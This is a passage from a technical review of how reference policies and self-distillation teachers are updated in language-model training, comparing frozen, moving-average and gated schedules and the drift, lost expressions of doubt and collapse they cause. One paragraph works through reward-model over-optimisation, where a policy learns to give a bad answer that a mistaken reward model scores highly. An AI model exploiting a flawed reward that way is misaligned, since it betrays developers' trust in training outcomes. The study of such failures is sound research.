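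The two studies differ in too many ways to settle the matter. Shah and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and used penalties from 0.05 upwards, at least 50 times as strong as the one in EMA-PG. Their models also answered without a search engine. WARP's low score doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either, since WARP differs from GRPO in other respects. For example, if the test included WARP's step back towards the initial weights, that step would have removed much of what the model had learned about searching. A direct comparison would keep GRPO and the moving reference and change only the level at which the penalty applies.

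### Longer runs and learned rewards

EMA-PG is the clearest case of a target network's update rule improving language-model RL, but its results provide little evidence about drift. With τ = 0.01 and an update every 10 steps, the starting weights still make up 61% of the reference after 500 steps and 37% after 1,000. Over a run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, that share would fall to 0.003%, and the reference would no longer be tied to the starting model. Gains in short runs therefore can't show that this setting is safe in long ones.

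The experiments also don't test whether a weaker frozen penalty would have done as well. Training collapsed at β = 0 and worked at β = 0.001, leaving a wide range between them untested.

Preference tuning usually starts with an instruction-tuned model, where there may be less to gain. In the earlier version of the paper, EMA-PG raised the instruction-tuned Qwen model's average search score from 33.6% to 37.0%, about a third of the improvement it gave the base model. TR-DPO's gains with Llama 3 shrank similarly.

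The greatest uncertainty is the reward, because these runs used only checkable rewards and so could not show over-optimisation of a reward model. In the example with A and B, suppose the rare continuation is bad but a reward model mistakenly scores it 1. The policy then gives the bad answer 87% of the time under the token-level penalty, which looked better when the reward was right, and 7% of the time under the sequence-level penalty. Both figures are for a frozen reference, and a moving one would let the share of bad answers rise further under either penalty.

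## Self-distillation from a slowly updated teacher

In *distillation*, a student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. On-policy self-distillation uses one language model in both roles. The teacher's prompt contains extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student's weights are trained so that it gives similar outputs without that information. The teacher is often a slowly updated copy of the student. This copy supplies the values that the student is trained to match, which the reference policy in EMA-PG does not, so its role is much closer to that of a target network.

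### How the method works

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, describe a simple version called OPSD. The student writes an answer y to a problem x. The teacher receives the problem, a reference solution c and the student's answer, and gives a probability to every possible next token at each position in that answer. The loss at position n is

D( π̄(·|x, c, y_<n) ‖ π(·|x, y_<n) )

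where π̄ is the teacher, π is the student, y_<n is the answer so far, and D is a measure of difference such as the KL divergence. Gradients flow only into the student. Each step raises the tokens that the teacher finds likelier than the student does and lowers the others. Every token therefore gets its own correction, whereas GRPO gives a whole answer a single reward.

OPSD freezes the teacher at the initial policy, which Zhao and colleagues say stabilises training and keeps the student from moving too far. SDPO, a similar method, gives the teacher error messages or an earlier correct answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of the field, describes SDPO's teacher as either a moving average of the student or a mixture of the student and the initial model. A third method, SDFT, gives the teacher an expert's demonstration and normally uses a moving average.

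### Extra information in place of a reward

Unlike a DQN label, the self-distillation loss contains no outside reward, and the extra information takes its place. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the paper that introduces SDFT, make this precise. A student that fits the teacher exactly satisfies

π(y|x) = π̄(y|x, c) = π̄(y|x) · exp(r)

with r = log [π̄(y|x, c) / π̄(y|x)]. This is the optimal policy for a KL-penalised objective with reward r, reference π̄ and β = 1. The slow copy therefore supplies both the reward and the reference, and updating it changes both, as in self-rewarding models.

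Whether repeated updates settle depends on how much the teacher's output still depends on its weights once it has the extra information. Suppose the first teacher shifts the log-odds of some behaviour by Δ, and the student learns this shift fully before a hard update. Suppose also that a change of 1 in the copy's log-odds without the information changes its log-odds with the information by k. After n such stages, the total shift is

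Δ (1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1))

The factor k acts like the discount factor in value learning. At k = 0 a new teacher gives the same targets as the old one, at k = 0.5 the shift never exceeds 2Δ, and at k = 1 the shift grows without limit.

The value of k can differ between features of an answer. A solution in the prompt largely determines the final answer whatever the weights are, so k should be small for the final answer. The style of reasoning depends much more on the weights, so its k may be close to 1. A moving teacher could then keep giving correct answers while its style drifts.

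### Two opposite results

Shenfeld and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medicine. On the tool-use task, the model solved 42% of examples by itself and all of them with a demonstration in its prompt, so a teacher given demonstrations was much more accurate than the student. They compared a frozen teacher, the current student, and a moving average of the student's weights. The frozen teacher gave stable training but a weaker student, because it did not reflect what the student had learned. Using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge, which they attribute to the feedback loop amplifying small random changes in token probabilities. The moving average was stable and gave the best results. They tried mixing rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, which give lags of 99, 49 and 19 steps.

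The moving average did not obviously cause harmful drift in these runs. After training on tool use, SDFT scored 70.6% on that task and averaged 65.4 on six tests of other abilities, close to the original model's 65.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations scored 63.2% on tool use and averaged 56.0 on the other tests.

Two months later, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found the opposite ranking. They used SDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on about 14,000 mathematics problems. With a frozen teacher that was given the full solution, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40% from its starting value of 54.7%. Updating the teacher at a rate of 0.05 shortened the answers more and lowered accuracy further.

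### How confidence feeds on itself

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to a loss of *epistemic verbalization*, the use of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" to express uncertainty. On a set of fairly hard problems, putting a full solution in the model's prompt cut its use of these words from 182.5 to 8.8 per answer and shortened its answers from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

The teacher therefore gives words like "Hmm" a low probability wherever the student uses them. At "Hmm", the divergence between student and teacher was up to 6.8 times the average over all frequent tokens. Training lowers the student's probability for these words, although the student has no solution to justify its confidence. Self-distillation reduced the average entropy of the student's next-token predictions from 0.378 to 0.248, while GRPO raised it slightly to 0.401.

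If the teacher moves, it inherits this confidence, and the solution in its prompt adds more. Suppose the student expresses doubt at 30% of the points where it could, and having the solution in the prompt halves the odds of expressing doubt. With a frozen teacher, the student settles at 18%. If k = 1 and each trained student becomes the next teacher, the rate then falls to 10%, 5%, 3% and 1%. If k = 0.5, the rate would stop falling at 10%.

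A soft update works the same way. If the student always caught up with its teacher, 100 updates at τ = 0.05 would produce six times the shift that a frozen teacher produces. A real student lags behind, so six is an upper limit for this example. Kim and colleagues measured the first half of the loop with a frozen teacher and inferred the second half from the shorter answers under a moving teacher.

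The lost words matter because they often precede a check. On one AIME problem about filling a grid with digits, the self-distilled model identified three conditions, missed a fourth and answered 1,000. The GRPO model identified the fourth condition, checked its work repeatedly and gave the correct answer, 45. Kim and colleagues also penalised ten such words during GRPO training. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing expressions of doubt causes part of the harm.

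The solutions in the teacher's prompt have an opposing effect. They are the model's own earlier correct answers, so they too can become shorter and less informative. Kim and colleagues use this to explain why, in a run with Qwen3-8B and a frozen teacher, the answers shortened sharply at first and then partly recovered.

### Lag, task, model or information

Lag alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Shenfeld and colleagues included in their search the same rate of 0.05 that did harm in mathematics. Lag could still explain part of the disagreement, since they also tried slower averages and Kim and colleagues did not.

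How much losing doubt harms a model probably depends on the task. The chemistry dataset contains only six main types of problem, while the mathematics models had to solve unfamiliar competition problems. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. But these small training sets did the most damage on unseen competition problems, so a test on familiar kinds of problem can miss the harm.

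But a moving teacher is not always harmful in mathematics. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Its average score on three competitions rose from 16.7% to 27.5% with a frozen teacher, 25.8% with a moving average at τ = 0.05 and 25.1% with the current student as teacher. The competitions have 90 problems in total, so the frozen teacher's lead over the moving average is one or two problems. All three teachers may have helped because a model that doesn't reason at length expresses less doubt for training to remove.

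The choice of extra information made a larger difference in that study. With a frozen teacher, the student scored 19.0% when the teacher's prompt contained only the final answer, 20.8% with a reference solution and 27.5% with a correct answer the student had written. More detail helped this model but did harm in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where the damage was smaller when they removed the long reasoning from the solution and kept only the final write-up. Robert and Qader cite another study in which the same information harmed thinking models and helped instruction-tuned ones.

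Even a thinking model can benefit from self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with demonstrations that contained no chain of reasoning. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and answers shortened only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. A combination of three conditions therefore best explains the disagreement: the model reasons at length, the teacher has the full reasoning in its prompt, and the test problems are unfamiliar. Under those conditions, the teacher's targets are harmful from the start, and moving the teacher makes them worse. When the targets are mostly helpful, a teacher that follows the student can pass on the student's progress.

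Nobody has tested this combination by varying the model, the information and the update rule in one experiment. Robert and Qader call for a comparison of update rules with the information held fixed, and say the only existing one is in the SDPO paper. They overlook the comparisons by Shenfeld and Kim and their colleagues, but these are also too narrow to settle the question.

### Hard and soft updates at equal lag

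The most detailed test of lag is in *When Should the Teacher Move?* by Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions. For each question, the student wrote four answers, and the teacher's prompt included another successful answer from the same group when there was one. (Robert and Qader describe this experiment as having no extra information, which doesn't match that set-up.) The table shows accuracy on 210 test questions after 100 steps and average entropy during training.

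| Teacher | Lag (steps) | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 0.5 | 22.5% | 0.90 |
| K = 10 | 4.5 | 66.9% | 0.55 |
| K = 20 | 9.5 | 62.9% | 0.60 |
| τ = 0.1 | 9 | 64.5% | 1.42 |
| K = 50 | 24.5 | 75.5% | 0.50 |
| τ = 0.04 | 24 | 71.3% | 0.73 |
| Frozen | – | 69.7% | 0.44 |

Copying the student into the teacher at every step failed almost at once. Sequences exceeded 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the run ended early without a test score. Zhang and colleagues had used the current student as the teacher with tolerable results, but they used half the learning rate, limited gradients to a tenth of the size, and trained only small added matrices instead of all the weights. Their student probably changed more slowly, which made a teacher with no lag less risky.

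Guo and colleagues conclude that stability comes from *isolation periods*, in which the teacher does not move, and not from the teacher's age. The entropy results support this conclusion, since entropy was lower with hard updates at lags of both 9 and 24 steps. The accuracy results are less clear. With hard updates, accuracy was 4.2 points higher at the longer lag, or about nine questions, but 1.6 points lower at the shorter one. The run with K = 50 also had only one teacher update before the last step, so its success mainly shows that one update can help.

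### Copying at the wrong moment

The ranking changed when Guo and colleagues continued some of these schedules to 300 steps, because the run with K = 50 collapsed. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% at step 187 to zero at step 189, as the model began to repeat itself. The same schedule collapsed with all three random seeds on both chemistry and biology.

They attribute the collapse to the update at step 150, when the student's entropy was unusually high. That hard update copied the unstable state into the teacher all at once, and the teacher then reinforced it. A control run supports this explanation. When they froze the K = 50 teacher at step 100, training did not collapse and finished at 76.5%.

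The moving average with τ = 0.04 avoided collapse but deteriorated gradually. Its accuracy peaked at 79.8% and ended at 71.3%, slightly below the 72.5% of a teacher frozen from the start. Run length may also help explain the conflicting results. Shenfeld and colleagues trained for only a few passes through the data and tested the checkpoint with the best validation score, so a late decline would not have lowered their moving average's test score.

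Entropy rose from about 0.7 to 3.0 during this decline, though, so the model was not reinforcing its own confidence. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that entropy fell. The direction of drift can differ between settings because a moving teacher can preserve any change the student makes, including random errors. Entropy is also a poor measure of variety. Robert and Qader cite a self-distilled model whose predictions had higher entropy than a GRPO model's, even though its answers were less varied.

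To prevent bad updates, Guo and colleagues propose *consolidation-gated teacher refresh*. It copies the student into the teacher only if enough steps have passed since the last update, the average reward has risen by a set amount, and the longest recent sequences are not too long compared with the average. On chemistry, the rule updated the teacher at steps 45, 85 and 130, then left it frozen because the reward never rose enough again, and accuracy ended at 80.6%. Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218. The rule also finished ahead of the other two schedules on biology, physics and tool use, although on biology it led the moving average by less than one question on a 50-question test.

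A developer can also use the student's progress without a continuing feedback loop. Zhang and colleagues trained a student for 50 updates, then reset it to its initial weights and used the trained copy as a frozen teacher for the first 25 updates of a new run. Their Qwen3-4B model reached 41.3%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary training with a frozen teacher. It reached 52.5% when they used a moving-average teacher to train the copy and again after the first 25 updates of the new run. The method resembles Pre-DPO, which also trains a guide and then starts again from the original model.

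### BYOL and the role of averaging

Averaged teachers predate self-distillation in language models. BYOL (2020) learns image features without labels by training one network to predict the features that a moving-average copy of it computes from another view of the same image. The loss would be zero if both networks gave every image the same features, a failure called collapse. BYOL avoids collapse, but not necessarily because of the averaging. According to Robert and Qader, a related method, SimSiam, avoids collapse without an average as long as no gradient flows into the target. When gradient does flow into the target, accuracy falls to 0.1%.

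BYOL also needs the student and teacher to differ in structure. In self-distillation, the extra information provides a difference automatically. But the self-distillation loss also has a useless solution, since it is zero if the model ignores the extra information. Stopping the gradient and averaging the weights don't by themselves guarantee that training produces a useful model.

### What carries over to preference tuning

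A self-distilled student that fits a frozen teacher exactly has nothing more to learn from it, because the objective fixes β at 1. This weakness doesn't carry over directly to preference tuning, where a developer can lower β.

Shifts do accumulate in the same way here, and one remedy also carries over. SDPO's option of mixing the student with the initial model resembles a fixed pull towards the initial model. If the mixture keeps a share a of the student's log-odds and takes the rest from the initial model, the total shift cannot exceed Δ/(1 − a), even at k = 1. At a = 0.5, this limit is twice the shift from a frozen teacher.

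Hard updates of a reference policy also risk copying the policy at a bad moment, especially if β is large enough to keep the policy close to that copy. The reward condition proposed by Guo and colleagues is harder to apply to preference tuning. Their rewards came from checking answers, but a learned reward can keep rising during over-optimisation, so the condition would allow the updates that it should block. Preference tuning would need a measure of quality separate from the learned reward.

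The confidence loop is less likely to carry over to preference tuning in the same form, because an external reward can counteract it. In the mathematics experiments, GRPO rewarded only correct answers and made the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 express slightly more doubt. Preference tuning has this protection only if its reward model gives higher scores to expressions of doubt when they are useful. If it gives higher scores to confident answers, each update of the reference lets the policy become even more confident.
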